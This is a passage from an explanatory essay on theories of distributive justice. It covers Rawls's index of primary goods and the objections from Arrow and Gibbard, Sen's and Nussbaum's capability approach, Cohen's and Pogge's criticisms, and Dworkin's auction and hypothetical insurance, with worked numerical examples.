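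Rawls would have rejected this use of his principle for two reasons. He meant it for the design of institutions and for representative social positions, and expressly excluded the division of goods among particular named people. He also assumed that everyone's physical and mental capacities were within a normal range, and postponed the question of special medical needs. The example shows what comparing people by money involves, but Rawls did not claim to have solved this case.

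When the total can vary, the difference principle no longer requires equality. If higher pay for skilled work led people to produce more, the three would have 55, 45 and 45. Everyone has more than 40, so this ranks above equality. It also ranks above 70, 44 and 44, although that total is larger by 13. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, objected that on such a principle the smallest gain to the worst-off outweighs any loss to the better-off that does not push them below the worst-off. A society might have to impoverish most of its members to pay for treatments that keep a few people barely alive. Rawls thought that such cases would not occur, because in practice the prospects of the rich and the poor rise together. Arrow answered that a government can easily benefit the rich at the expense of the poor, for instance by cutting both high tax rates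 and welfare payments. He added that if everyone's prospects did rise together, the difference principle and the sum of utilities would recommend the same policies.

### What happens with several goods

Arrow also raised the problem of the index. He imagined a haemophiliac who needs treatment costing about $4,000 a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. With the same income as everyone else, this person would be worse off. If Rawls responded by adding health to the list of primary goods, he would have to say how much income makes up for a given amount of ill health, and people differ about that. Arrow concluded that with more than one primary good, combining them is in principle as difficult as comparing utilities between people.

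Suppose there are two goods, income (a) and authority at work (b), each counted from a minimum that everybody has. The bundle (4, 0) is then four extra units of income and no extra authority. An evaluator who gives the two goods equal weight uses the index a + b, on which (4, 0) scores 4 and (0, 6) scores 6. But suppose everyone cares three times as much about a unit of income as about a unit of authority, so that their preferences follow 3a + b. Then (4, 0) scores 12 and (0, 6) scores 6. If the choice is between giving everyone (4, 0) and giving everyone (0, 6), an evaluator using the index would choose (0, 6), although everyone prefers (4, 0). This violates the Pareto principle for preferences, as Kaplow and Shavell said any non-welfarist method would.

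The obvious remedy is to take the weights from people's preferences. That works if everyone has the same preferences, since a single formula, such as 3a + b, can then serve as the index for all. Suppose instead that Ann's preferences follow 3a + b and Bill's follow a + 3b, and that Ann has (0, 4) while Bill has (4, 0). The table gives four ways of deciding who is worse off.

| Scale | Ann, with (0, 4) | Bill, with (4, 0) | Worse off |
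|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's weights for both, 3a + b | 4 | 12 | Ann |
| Bill's weights for both, a + 3b | 12 | 4 | Bill |
| Each by their own preferences, in units of income | 4/3 | 4 | Ann |
| Each by their own preferences, in units of authority | 4 | 4/3 | Bill |

The first two rows apply one person's preferences to both people. The last two express each person's situation as the amount of a single good that they would find just as good as what they have. Ann would find 4/3 units of income just as good as her four units of authority, while Bill already has four units of income. This method respects both sets of preferences, but the answer depends on which good the evaluator uses as the yardstick. Economists who use equivalent income accept this kind of dependence and try to justify a particular yardstick. An evaluator could avoid the dependence by comparing how much Ann and Bill each get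 out of their bundles, but that would be a comparison of utilities, which primary goods were supposed to replace.

An index with only one good still faces the first half of the dilemma, because leaving a good out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Rawls credits Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls’ Difference Principle*, with showing that the difference principle conflicts with the Pareto principle even when income is the only good in the index. For example, if everyone could earn 40 for a fifty-hour week or 38 for a thirty-five-hour week, everyone might prefer the second, but an index of income would rank the first higher.

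Arrow also objected that if Rawls may reduce everyone's situation to a single good, utilitarians may do the same. They could assume that everybody gets the same satisfaction from the same income, and that each extra unit adds a little less than the one before. The sum of utilities would then be largest when Ada, Ben and Cleo have 40 each, which is also the result of the difference principle. Arrow conceded that Rawls's approach has one advantage, since finding the worst-off person requires less comparison between people than adding up utilities.

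### Goods in place of voters

Arrow's theorem about voting gives a more general reason why the index is hard to construct. If the goods are treated as voters and the social positions as candidates, each good gives a ranking of the positions by how much of it they bring. The Pareto principle requires a position that brings more of every good to rank higher, and independence requires the ranking of two positions to depend only on how each good ranks those two. If there are at least three positions, any rule that meets Arrow's conditions must make one good a dictator, meaning that a position with more of that good always ranks above a position with less, whatever the amounts of the other goods. Counting each good as a vote shows how an attempt at compromise can fail. In the following table, 3 is the highest amount and 1 the lowest.

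| Position | Income | Authority | Self-respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If social position P is better than Q on income and authority, Q is better than R on income and self-respect, and R is better than P on authority and self-respect, nobody can say which position is the worst without an index that weights these goods. The difference principle therefore cannot be applied.

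An evaluator can avoid the theorem by using amounts as well as rankings. Income comes in units, so a rule that considers only who has more of it ignores how much more they have. If every good had a natural zero and a unit, the evaluator could multiply the amounts, and changing the units would not affect the ranking. But the evaluator would still have to choose weights. The product ab ranks the bundle (1, 6) above (4, 1), by 6 to 4, while a³b ranks (4, 1) higher, by 64 to 6. Authority and the social bases of self-respect also have no obvious unit.

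Several authors applied the methods of social choice theory to Rawls's index. Plott (1978) presented an impossibility result in *Rawls's Theory of Justice*. In 1988 the economist Douglas Blair characterised the procedures for combining several primary goods into an ordinal index that are consistent with Rawls's analysis. He found only very simple and unattractive ones, in which some goods count for radically more than others. Lexical priority is one such procedure. Rawls had defended it for liberty over money, but it is much less plausible for goods further down the list. If income had lexical priority over authority, the smallest pay rise would justify taking away any amount of say over one's work.

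Gibbard thought that Rawls gave no adequate directions for constructing the index, and proposed doing without it. His version of the difference principle relies on a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, which ranks some pairs of prospects and leaves others unranked. The simplest partial ordering of bundles of goods counts one as better than another only if it contains more of at least one good and no less of any other. It does not rank (0, 6) against (4, 0), so it cannot rank the bundle that everyone likes less above the other. But many real choices are between bundles like these, and an evaluator who cannot rank them needs another way to choose.

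### Rawls's answers

Rawls acknowledged the problem in 1971 and had three answers to it. The first is lexical priority. If liberties and fair opportunities are equal for everyone, nobody has to weigh them against money. This removes the most contentious weights from the index, but powers, income and self-respect still have to be weighted. Rawls justified the priority by arguing that once people have reached a certain level of wealth, they would not accept less liberty in return for a higher income. Arrow points out that this is an empirical claim, and that if it is true, a utilitarian will also put liberty first, because liberty already comes first in each person's utility. Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, thinks that Rawls stipulates the priority with very little ground, and describes his whole treatment of the index as "arbitrary in the extreme".

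Rawls's second answer is that the difference principle requires an index only for the least advantaged. People with more authority usually have more income too, so the worst-off group has the least of both and comes last whatever the weights are. Income and wealth can then stand in for the other goods. This identifies the group as long as the goods do go together, though Rawls admitted that where to draw the line around it is somewhat arbitrary. But income and wealth alone do not determine what would benefit the group most. Suppose that one economic system gives its members 10 units of income and 2 of authority, and another gives them 9 and 5. The second is better for them only if a unit of authority is worth more than a third of a unit of income. Rawls conceded in 1982 that income and wealth alone presumably cannot settle the choice between a democracy with widespread private property and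 democratic socialism, since that choice also involves powers and self-respect.

For choices like this, Rawls suggested taking the point of view of a representative member of the group and asking which combination of goods it would be rational to prefer. He admitted that this relies on intuition, but it makes the problem much smaller. Once it is clear who is worst off, one person's ranking of bundles is enough, and nobody has to compare Ann's bundle with Bill's. A difficulty arises only if members of the group disagree. If Ann and Bill both belong to it, and Ann prefers (4, 0) for everyone in the group while Bill prefers (0, 4), a "representative" preference can match only one of theirs.

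The third answer, developed in the 1982 essay, is that primary goods are what people need as citizens, whatever they prefer. Rawls thought citizens have two basic capacities, one for understanding and acting on principles of justice and one for forming, revising and pursuing their own aims. Primary goods are the conditions and means that people normally need to develop and use these capacities. A strong desire does not by itself give someone a claim on society, just as a strong religious conviction does not justify suppressing other religions. On this view, the fact that everyone would prefer a different bundle is not a decisive objection to an index. Rawls said he did not consider the conflict with the Pareto principle a serious problem, because that principle has only a subordinate place in his theory.

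This is a good reply when the bundle people prefer would deprive them of something they need as citizens, such as their political rights, but a weaker one when the choice is between income and either shorter hours or authority at work. If everyone understands the options and prefers (4, 0), it is hard to see which of their needs justifies giving them (0, 6). The appeal to needs also provides a list of goods and a rough order of importance, but no rate for exchanging income for authority.

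Rawls left the weights in the index to later political decisions. He thought the original position had to fix only the index's general form and a few constraints, such as the priority of liberty, and that legislators could set the weights when they knew more about their society. This casts doubt on Arrow's claim that comparing goods is as hard as comparing utilities. Robbins's objection to comparing satisfaction does not apply to the weights, because legislators who disagree about the weight of authority at work can give each other reasons, and once they have fixed it, anyone can check the result. But people in the original position would then be agreeing to the difference principle without knowing what it will require when some people have more of one good and less of another. The least advantaged, whose prospects depend most on the weights, may also have the fewest votes when the legislature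 sets them.

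## From goods to capabilities: Sen and Nussbaum, from 1979

On an index of primary goods, the least advantaged people are those with the fewest goods, even if others can do less with larger shares. In *Equality of What?*, the 1979 lecture on which Ada and Ben are based, Sen argued that comparisons of goods and of utilities both miss what people are able to do. He applied three theories of equality to the case of one disabled person.

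### The disabled person and the pleasure-wizard

Sen imagines a fixed income shared between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard", who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Sen gives no figures, but suppose the income is 200 units, and that utility is the square root of income for the disabled person and twice the square root for the pleasure-wizard.

A utilitarian moves money between the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard until one more unit would add the same amount to either's utility, which happens when they have 40 and 160 respectively. Sen objects that the disabled person is now worse off in two ways, because he gets less utility from any given income and also has a lower income. Leximin on utility puts the worse-off person first, so it gives the disabled person 160 and the pleasure-wizard 40, which leaves them with equal utility. An evaluator who applies Rawls's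 difference principle to money gives each of them 100, regardless of the disability.

Sen then supposes that the disabled person is as cheerful as Ada, perhaps because he expects little from life or believes he will be rewarded after death. (Whether such contentment should count for less is the problem of adaptive preferences.) Suppose his temperament adds 10 to his utility whatever his income. An extra unit of money still does less for him than for Ada, so a utilitarian would still divide the money in the same way. But with 100 units each, both now have a utility of 20, so a supporter of leximin has no reason to give him more.

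| Rule | Disabled person / pleasure-wizard | The same, if the disabled person is contented |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | 40 / 160 | 40 / 160 |
| Leximin on utility | 160 / 40 | 100 / 100 |
| Difference principle applied to money | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Sen thought the contented man still has a claim to help, because he cannot get about. No compromise between the three rules would give him more than half the money. Sen concluded that all three leave out "basic capabilities", a person's ability to do certain basic things, such as moving about, getting enough nourishment and taking part in community life.

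Sen was careful not to overstate what the case proves. A utilitarian would give a disabled person more income if an extra unit did more for him than for others, which may well be true but is not guaranteed. A utilitarian could also choose utility numbers that reflect the moral importance of each person's needs, but those numbers would no longer describe satisfaction. The last step of the argument relies on the judgement that a cheerful person who cannot leave the house is still missing something important. People who believe that only satisfaction matters will not share this judgement, and the lecture gives them little reason to change their minds.

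### The charge of fetishism and Rawls's reply

Rawls had defended his approach in 1975 by arguing that hard cases can distort moral judgement, because they make people think of distant others whose fate arouses pity. Sen answered that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He added that the problem goes far beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size, which affects how much food and clothing they require.

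His more general charge was that Rawls's framework has an element of "fetishism". Sen saw advantage as a relationship between persons and goods, whereas Rawls treated the goods themselves as the advantage. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, compare this charge with Marx's criticism of commodity fetishism. Utilitarians do not make this mistake, because they value income only for the happiness it creates or the desires it satisfies. But Sen thought they picked the wrong relationship, since they consider a person's mental reaction to goods instead of what the goods enable the person to do. He presented basic capabilities as an extension of Rawls's own concerns. For instance, Rawls included the social bases of self-respect in his list because self-respect matters, and if people were all very similar, measuring those bases instead of self-respect itself would do little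 harm.

Rawls replied in the late 1980s and the 1990s that his list does rest on a relationship between persons and goods, since citizens need these goods to develop and use their two basic capacities. He assumed that everyone has these capacities to at least the minimum degree that a lifetime of social cooperation requires. If illness or accident pushes someone below this minimum, legislators who know how common such misfortunes are can provide medical care to bring that person back up to it. He thought differences in ability above the minimum raise no further problem of justice as long as opportunities are fair.

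This reply works better for a temporary injury, such as a broken leg, than for a permanent disability. Nussbaum objected in 2006 that the citizens for whom Rawls designs his principles do not include people with severe cognitive impairments, who may never reach the minimum. Sen's 1990 argument applies even to citizens well above the minimum. Two of them with the same primary goods may differ in how far they can pursue their aims, so an index of goods measures the means to freedom rather than how much freedom each person has.

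### Goods, characteristics and functionings

Sen set out a formal model in a short book, *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). For one person, it has these parts:

- x is a bundle of goods, such as a bicycle and some food.
- c(x) lists the characteristics of these goods, such as the transport that the bicycle offers and the calories in the food. Characteristics are the same whoever owns the goods.
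- f is a "utilisation function", one way for this person to turn characteristics into functionings. F is the set of all the ways open to them.
- b = f(c(x)) is the resulting list of functionings, with one entry for each thing the person does or is.

If X is the set of bundles the person could obtain, their capability set is

Q(X) = { f(c(x)) : f in F, x in X },

which contains every list of functionings they could reach by choosing some bundle and some way of using it. Happiness comes later in the model, as a further function of b. Sen keeps it separate from the valuation of b, because being happy with a life is different from judging it to be good.

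F varies from person to person. Identical bicycles have the same characteristics whoever owns them, but a bicycle gives no mobility to someone who cannot ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), in its 2020 revision, sorts the relevant conversion factors into personal ones, such as physical condition and having learned to cycle; social ones, such as customs that stop women from cycling; and environmental ones, such as the state of the roads. A government can therefore increase mobility without handing out bicycles, by building cycle paths or ending such customs.

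Basu and López-Calva trace the role of social factors back to Adam Smith, who noted that the ancient Greeks lived comfortably without linen, while a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Appearing in public without shame is the same functioning in both places but requires different goods. Sen concluded that poverty is relative when measured in commodities but absolute when measured in capabilities.

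Countries also differ in what their income brings. Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, compares national income per head with life expectancy in 1984. South Africa had $2,340 and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had $310 and 69 years, and Sri Lanka $360 and 70 years. These figures show that average income is a poor guide to how long people live. They are weaker evidence about conversion, because Sen attributes much of South Africa's result to its unequal distribution of income, which would also concern an evaluator who looked only at goods.

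### Equal capability for Ada, Ben and Cleo

Ada, Ben and Cleo compare differently in this model. Suppose the two functionings are getting about, which is 1 or 0, and everything else, measured by the money left to spend on it. If each person has 40 units, Cleo can reach (1, 40). Getting about costs Ada 30 units, so she can reach (1, 10), or (0, 40) if she stays at home. Cleo could do either and more, so Ada has the smaller capability set. Ben's capability set is the same as Cleo's, because his expensive tastes affect how much he enjoys his options but not what they are.

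If Ada gets 60 and the others get 30 each, all three can reach (1, 30). But if Ada gets the whole 60 in cash, she can also stay at home and spend it all on other things, which the others cannot do. A town that wants all three to have the same set would pay for her transport directly and give everyone 30 to spend. From 1990, economists took up the separate problem of how to compare sets when neither contains the other.

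Ada receives 60 in cash and her satisfaction is 60, while Cleo's is 30 and Ben's is 15. The most satisfied person has therefore received the most money. For Sen this is right, because Ada's cheerfulness does not help her leave the house. Ben may reply that his dissatisfaction is just as real as her immobility. Whether society should compensate him depends on whether people are responsible for their tastes.

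### Achievement, freedom and agency

A person who fasts and a person who has no food may be equally undernourished. Their achieved functioning is the same, but the one who fasts could have eaten, so their capability sets differ. Sen, Nussbaum and most other capability theorists want governments to secure capabilities, so that people are able to eat well but remain free to fast.

A person has the capability for a list of functionings only if they can achieve all of them at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent who could either take a job that pays for the family's food or stay at home and give the children the care they need, but not both. An evaluator who checked the two options separately would exaggerate what the parent is able to do. Capability can also depend on other people's choices. Each member of a couple with small children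 may be able to take a demanding job, but only if the other does not.

Cases like the couple are one reason to record what people achieve as well as what they could have achieved. Basu and López-Calva think an evaluator should ideally know both. If somebody spent the year in Poland and did not go to Florida, it matters whether they preferred Poland, lacked the money or failed to get a visa. Achievements are also easier to observe, and they matter more for infants and people with advanced dementia, whom others must feed whether or not they can choose to eat. Sen suggested combining achievements and opportunities in "refined functionings", which describe an achievement together with the available alternatives, so that fasting is a different functioning from starving.

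Sen drew a second distinction, between well-being and agency. Well-being is how well a person's own life is going, and agency is their pursuit of whatever goals they value. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for justice in dangerous places may achieve more of what they value but be worse off. So people with more freedom can end up with less well-being without having made a mistake. An official deciding whether the campaigner needs help should look at their well-being, but one deciding whether to let them travel to a dangerous place should consider their agency.

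### Comparisons without agreed weights

In his 1979 lecture Sen admitted that basic capabilities have an index problem comparable to Rawls's. He thought that broadly shared preferences would rank some combinations and that each society's conventions would have to rank the rest. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) gave more attention to what an evaluator can do without settling all the weights. He applied the simplest partial ordering of bundles of goods, which he calls "dominance", to the valuable things in a life. Even dominance requires agreement on which things are valuable, and it fails if people disagree about whether one of them is good or bad.

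Sen's second method, which he had already applied to income inequality in 1973, can rank more pairs. The evaluator takes every weighting that seems acceptable and accepts only the rankings that all of them produce. The two formulas from the discussion of Rawls's index, 3a + b and a + 3b, illustrate this if a and b now stand for two functionings, such as health and mobility. The life (5, 2) beats (1, 3) by 17 to 6 on the first formula and by 11 to 10 on the second, so the method ranks it higher. Dominance does not rank this pair, because the first life has more health and the second more mobility. The formulas rank (4, 0) and (0, 4) in opposite orders, so the method does not rank that pair.

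Sen did not see such gaps as a defect, because an evaluator can often identify the worst deprivations without being able to rank every life. The method works well when the acceptable weightings are similar, but it approaches dominance when they differ widely. Someone still has to decide which weightings are acceptable.

### Nussbaum's list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who worked with Sen in the 1980s, thought that a theory of justice has to say which capabilities matter. She proposed ten:

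- life, of normal length
- bodily health, including nourishment and shelter
- bodily integrity, such as moving about freely and being safe from assault
- senses, imagination and thought, which require an education
- emotions, including being able to love and to grieve
- practical reason, or forming a view of the good and planning one's life
- affiliation, or living with others on terms of mutual respect
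- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work

Nussbaum argues that a life without any one of these falls short of human dignity, so every country should write them into its constitution and guarantee each citizen a minimum level, or threshold, of each. She keeps the items abstract so that countries can interpret them locally, and she regards the list as open to revision. She also rejects trade-offs between the items, so the list has no weights. More play, for example, cannot make up for a lack of bodily integrity.

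Suppose the threshold for mobility requires Ada to get about, and meeting the other thresholds takes 20 units per person. Ada then needs 50 units, and Ben and Cleo need 20 each. The remaining 30 can go to anybody, because Nussbaum calls her theory partial and says nothing about what justice requires above the thresholds. If the town had only 80 units, it could not bring all three up to the thresholds. Nussbaum would say that any choice then wrongs someone. This may be true, but the town would still have to choose, and a list without weights would give it little help.

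Sen has always declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. He objects to theorists choosing a "canonical" list without public discussion, partly because the relevant capabilities depend on the purpose. A study of extreme poverty needs only a few, while a study of a rich country needs others. He also thinks communities should decide their own priorities, and he has used different selections in his empirical work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has never explained in detail how the public should make the selection.

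Nussbaum has a good argument for going further, which is that some capabilities are bad or trivial. A husband may be able to beat his wife with impunity, and a factory owner may be able to pollute a river. An evaluator who wants to expand capabilities must know which ones to restrict, and a local majority may get this wrong. Her opponents worry about who writes the list. The philosopher Alison Jaggar argues that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. The philosopher Rutger Claassen defends Nussbaum by arguing that a philosopher who proposes a list contributes to democratic debate as a citizen and need not claim authority over it.

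### Resources adjusted for need

Followers of Rawls doubt that capabilities could replace primary goods as a public standard. A capability set consists mostly of options a person did not take, so knowing that Ada stayed in all week does not show whether she could have gone out. Rawls feared that a standard that required so much information would prevent citizens from judging for themselves whether their institutions are just. He also suspected that any index of capabilities would depend on one controversial view of the good life. Sen replied that partial orderings avoid this, because people with different views can agree on many of the rankings.

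Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, argued in 2002 that a theory of resources can take account of most of the differences Sen describes. If buses have steps that wheelchair users cannot climb, the town has spent public money on a service that excludes some citizens, and an evaluator can object to this without measuring anyone's capabilities. The town could also adopt a rule that wheelchair users get 30 extra units, which anyone can check. Ada, Ben and Cleo would then have 60, 30 and 30, as they would under equal capability.

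Capability theorists can reply that the town needed the idea of capability to arrive at the figure of 30, because the rule makes sense only as a way of enabling Ada to get about. This seems right, but it supports only the modest conclusion that capabilities help to explain why some distributions of resources are fair. Pogge can accept that and still prefer resources as the public standard.

The two sides disagree more about differences that institutions did not cause. Pogge thinks a just society should offer everyone a fair share of resources but need not make up for every difference in natural endowment. He also objects that a capability theorist has to tell some citizens that their endowments are inferior. A deaf person may find that insulting and may blame a society that communicates mostly by sound. Conversion factors provide an answer, since capability depends on the environment as much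 as on the body, so an evaluator can describe a deaf person's disadvantage as a shortage of interpreters. But some disadvantages, such as constant pain, would remain in any environment. In these cases a capability theorist has to say that one person's natural situation is worse than another's, and it is hard to see how a society could decide whom to help without ever saying this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against judging either Rawls's theory or the capability approach the better one, because Rawls offered a theory of just political institutions and the capability approach is a general way of comparing how people are doing. It adds that capability theorists have not yet sufficiently rebutted all the Rawlsian criticisms.

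### Cohen's midfare

The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed with Sen that goods do something for people that comes between having the goods and getting utility from them. He called it "midfare" in 1990. He objected that Sen used the word "capability" both for what goods do for people and for what goods enable people to do.

Food nourishes a baby and clothes keep it warm, but the baby exercises no capability in either case. Similarly, if a government gets rid of malarial mosquitoes, everyone in the area benefits, including people who have never heard of malaria. Cohen thought that midfare has three parts: goods give people capabilities, contribute to valuable states when people exercise those capabilities, and bring about some valuable states directly. He accused Sen of "athleticism", by which he meant exaggerating how much of a good life consists in activity and choice.

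Sen replied in 1992 that people can have a freedom without controlling the process that provides it. Almost everyone would choose to live without malaria, so a government that eradicates it increases people's freedom by giving them what they would have chosen. This argument works for adults who would choose the result, but not for babies, who have no relevant choices. In such cases capability theorists usually turn to achieved functionings instead, which concedes much of Cohen's point, because counting functionings directly implies that being well nourished matters in itself.

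### Who sets the weights

The economist Robert Sugden, reviewing Sen's work in 1993, asked how far anyone could use the framework in practice. There are very many functionings, reasonable people disagree about what makes a good life, and nobody had settled how to value a set of options. Economists who measure real income weight goods by their market prices, which reflect what people are willing to pay. Sen replied that a convenient set of weights may still be the wrong one. Prices do not cover health or freedom from assault, and they give more influence to people with more money.

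Sugden later objected to Sen's definition of the relevant capabilities as those that people "have reason to value". Somebody has to decide what people have reason to value, and a public body that does so can override what individuals actually want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three readings of the phrase. People may have reason to value what they themselves have concluded is valuable, what they would value after proper reflection or public discussion, or whatever is in fact valuable. If a smoker has thought about the risks and still values smoking, being able to smoke counts on the first reading. On the second, it depends on whether further discussion would have changed the smoker's mind, and on the third, a critic can say that the smoker is wrong. Sugden's objection is strongest against the second and third readings, but on the first an evaluator can do little for people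 who have reasoned their way into accepting a bad situation.

Other capability theorists have proposed procedures for setting the weights, such as letting the affected group vote or measuring how much each functioning contributes to life satisfaction. Using life satisfaction would make it the ultimate standard again, and functionings would matter only as its causes. Researchers who build statistical indices often base the weights on the available data.

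The encyclopedia entry *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov 2025) bases the approach on two claims, that the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance and that well-being should be understood in terms of capabilities and functionings. Neither claim includes a list of capabilities or weights for them, so two councillors could accept both claims and still disagree about whether a town that can afford only one should build Ada's ramps or a clinic.

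## Dworkin's equality of resources: auction, envy test and insurance, from 1981

Sen objected to using market prices as weights partly because richer people have more influence on them. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed using the prices that would arise if everyone had the same amount to spend. He held that a society treats its members as equals when it devotes an equal share of resources to each person's life. He rejected equal satisfaction as the goal, mainly because it gives extra resources to people with expensive tastes, and argued that only some form of market can determine what an equal share is.

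### The island auction

Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors on an island whose resources belong to nobody. If they each took the same amount of everything, some would have things they do not want. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that an equal share should depend both on what its recipient wants and on what everyone who goes without it wants. Identical bundles fail the first requirement, and equal satisfaction fails the second because the size of a person's share then depends on that person's tastes alone.

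Instead, each survivor receives the same number of clamshells, which are useful only for bidding. An auctioneer names a price for every item and adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to change their bids. The resulting division must pass the envy test, which it fails if anyone would rather have another person's whole bundle than their own. The test concerns preferences, so a division can fail it even if no survivor feels envy. Varian (1985) pointed out in *Dworkin on Equality of Resources* that economists had already studied many of these ideas. The *Editors' Note* to his essay credits the idea of an envy-free division to the economists Duncan Foley and Varian.

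Suppose two bidders, Dina and Emil, have 100 shells each to spend on 12 bottles of wine and 12 loaves of bread. Whatever the prices, Dina spends three quarters of her shells on wine and Emil spends three quarters of his on bread. Together they spend 100 shells on each good, so every bottle and every loaf costs 8⅓ shells. Dina gets 9 bottles and 3 loaves, and Emil gets 3 bottles and 9 loaves. Each could have bought the other's bundle for the same 100 shells and chose not to, so neither envies the other. This reasoning holds for any number of people and goods, as long as everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices.

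The prices also measure how much other people want the goods in each person's share. If Emil liked wine as much as Dina does, wine would attract 150 shells and bread only 50. A bottle would cost 12½ shells and a loaf just over 4, and each bidder would get 6 bottles and 6 loaves. Dina would have three fewer bottles, with the same tastes and budget, because Emil now wants wine more. On this measure, as the Pomona notes put it, a tiny apartment in Manhattan could be equal in value to a large ranch in Wyoming. Rawls needed legislators to weight the goods in his index, whereas on the island the bidding sets the weights.

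### Envy-freeness without an auction

The philosopher Joseph Heath objected in 2004 that Dworkin overstated the link between the auction and the envy test. A division can pass the test without any auction. If Dina and Emil take 6 bottles and 6 loaves each, neither envies the other, although both would prefer the result of the bidding. The result of an auction with unequal budgets can also pass. If Dina has 120 shells and Emil has 80, she gets 9.8 bottles and 4 loaves, and he gets 2.2 bottles and 8 loaves. Dina is richer, but Emil likes bread so much that he prefers his own bundle.

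This gap narrows as the number of people grows. If other people with 80 shells shared Dina's tastes, they would envy her. The auction also needs idealised conditions. With only two bidders, Dina can gain by pretending to care less about wine. If she spent 60 shells on wine instead of 75, its price would fall and she would get about 8.5 bottles and 4.2 loaves, which she prefers to 9 and 3.

Heath concluded, it seems correctly, that equality creates no presumption in favour of real markets, where buyers start with very unequal sums and sellers may set prices. His objection is weaker against Dworkin's use of the auction to define equality, which requires only the claim that shares are equal when each has the same opportunity cost to other people.

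### Production and luck

The survivors leave the auction with equal shares, but the equality does not last. Some farm better than others, some work harder, some fall ill and some lose their crops to a storm. Soon many would rather have someone else's bundle.

Dworkin did not regard all of these differences as unequal shares, because he applied the envy test to what people do as well as what they own. Envy of a neighbour's large harvest counts only if the person would also take on the neighbour's long hours. Arnsperger (1997), in *Reformulating Equality of Resources*, argues that economists misread the criterion, largely because Dworkin was imprecise, and that both the envy test and the preferences it uses need restating.

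Dworkin distinguished option luck, the outcome of a risk that a person should have anticipated and could have declined, from brute luck, the outcome of a risk that nobody chose in this sense. If two people with equal money make the same bet at a casino and one wins, the loser would like to swap chips, but Dworkin saw no inequality between them because they had the same money and took the same gamble. Insurance turns some brute luck into option luck. If one islander insures her house, another spends the money on a trip, and an earthquake destroys both houses, the uninsured islander has no complaint. Dworkin accepted that the distinction is a matter of degree. He also thought that sharing the winnings with the losers would end gambling and take away a kind of life that both winners and losers want.

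The economist Marc Fleurbaey doubts that anyone should bear the consequences of bad luck merely because they took a risk. In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, Fleurbaey (2007) describes a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet to feel the wind, crashes at that moment and cannot pay for the operation he needs. He chose to ride without a helmet but did not choose to crash, and even people who like gambling rarely want to lose.

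In Fleurbaey's numerical example, everyone starts with 40 units of wealth. Cautious people keep it, while entrepreneurs invest it, and three quarters of the entrepreneurs double their money and the rest lose everything. If people bear their option luck, the lucky entrepreneurs have 80 and the unlucky ones nothing. If the entrepreneurs share the results among themselves, each has 60, so they still benefit on average from taking the risk. Fleurbaey allows that an evaluator might instead leave the losers with nothing because each could have kept a safe 40. This reason doesn't involve blaming anyone for bad luck, and it seems the better defence of Dworkin's verdict. It works well for investors but badly for the motorcyclist, who may die.

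Lindblom (2015), in *Equality of resources, risk, and the ideal market*, objects that all of Dworkin's markets rely on the economist Gérard Debreu's model of a perfect market, in which nobody faces uncertainty. People in this market cannot gamble, so the model gives no basis for holding them responsible for option luck. Lindblom thinks the model supports a high social safety net instead of insurance. Economists can bring risk into the model by treating a unit of money to be paid if a certain event happens as a separate good with its own price. But this makes the model even more remote from real markets, because there would have to be a price for every possible event.

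### Insurance against Ada's condition

No company sells insurance against a disability the customer was born with. Dworkin therefore asked how much cover people would buy if everyone faced the same risk of becoming disabled. A government could then collect the average premium through taxes and pay the average cover to everyone with the disability.

In an example with Ada, Ben and Cleo as the customers, each has 40 units of money and a one-in-three risk of having to spend 30 on getting about, as Ada does. On average one of the three will claim, so an insurer with no running costs can offer 30 units of cover for a premium of 10, or 15 units for a premium of 5.

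| Cover | Premium | Money (Ada / Ben / Cleo) | Left after the cost of getting about |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 / 40 / 40 | 10 / 40 / 40 |
| 15 | 5 | 50 / 35 / 35 | 20 / 35 / 35 |
| 30 | 10 | 60 / 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 / 30 |

People who dislike risk and want to be able to get around would buy the full 30, because at these prices it removes the risk at no average cost. The resulting division is the same as under equal capability, but nobody had to decide how much mobility matters to a good life. It does not depend on Ada's cheerfulness or give Ben anything extra for his tastes.

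People might not buy full cover, however, because real insurers have running costs and some people would rather stay at home more often than pay 10 units for a policy they will probably never need. If the average customer bought 15 units of cover, Ada would have 20 left after paying for transport and the others 35, and Dworkin would regard their resources as equal.

Ada could reasonably disagree. She would still prefer Cleo's money and legs to her own, so the division fails the envy test, according to Pomona College's notes on a class discussion of the article. Dworkin did not apply the test here because people cannot exchange their bodies, and he offered insurance as the nearest substitute. In 2003 he described the core of his theory as an equal opportunity to insure against bad luck or, where that is impossible, the compensation that people would probably have insured for.

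Ada never had this opportunity, so it is odd to say that the scheme turns her brute luck into option luck. The amount she receives also depends on the average person's attitude to risk, which may differ greatly from hers. And if the average policy does not pay for a disabled person's food and housing, the government would fail to meet the theory's aim of treating every person's life as equally important.

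### When people would insure the wrong way

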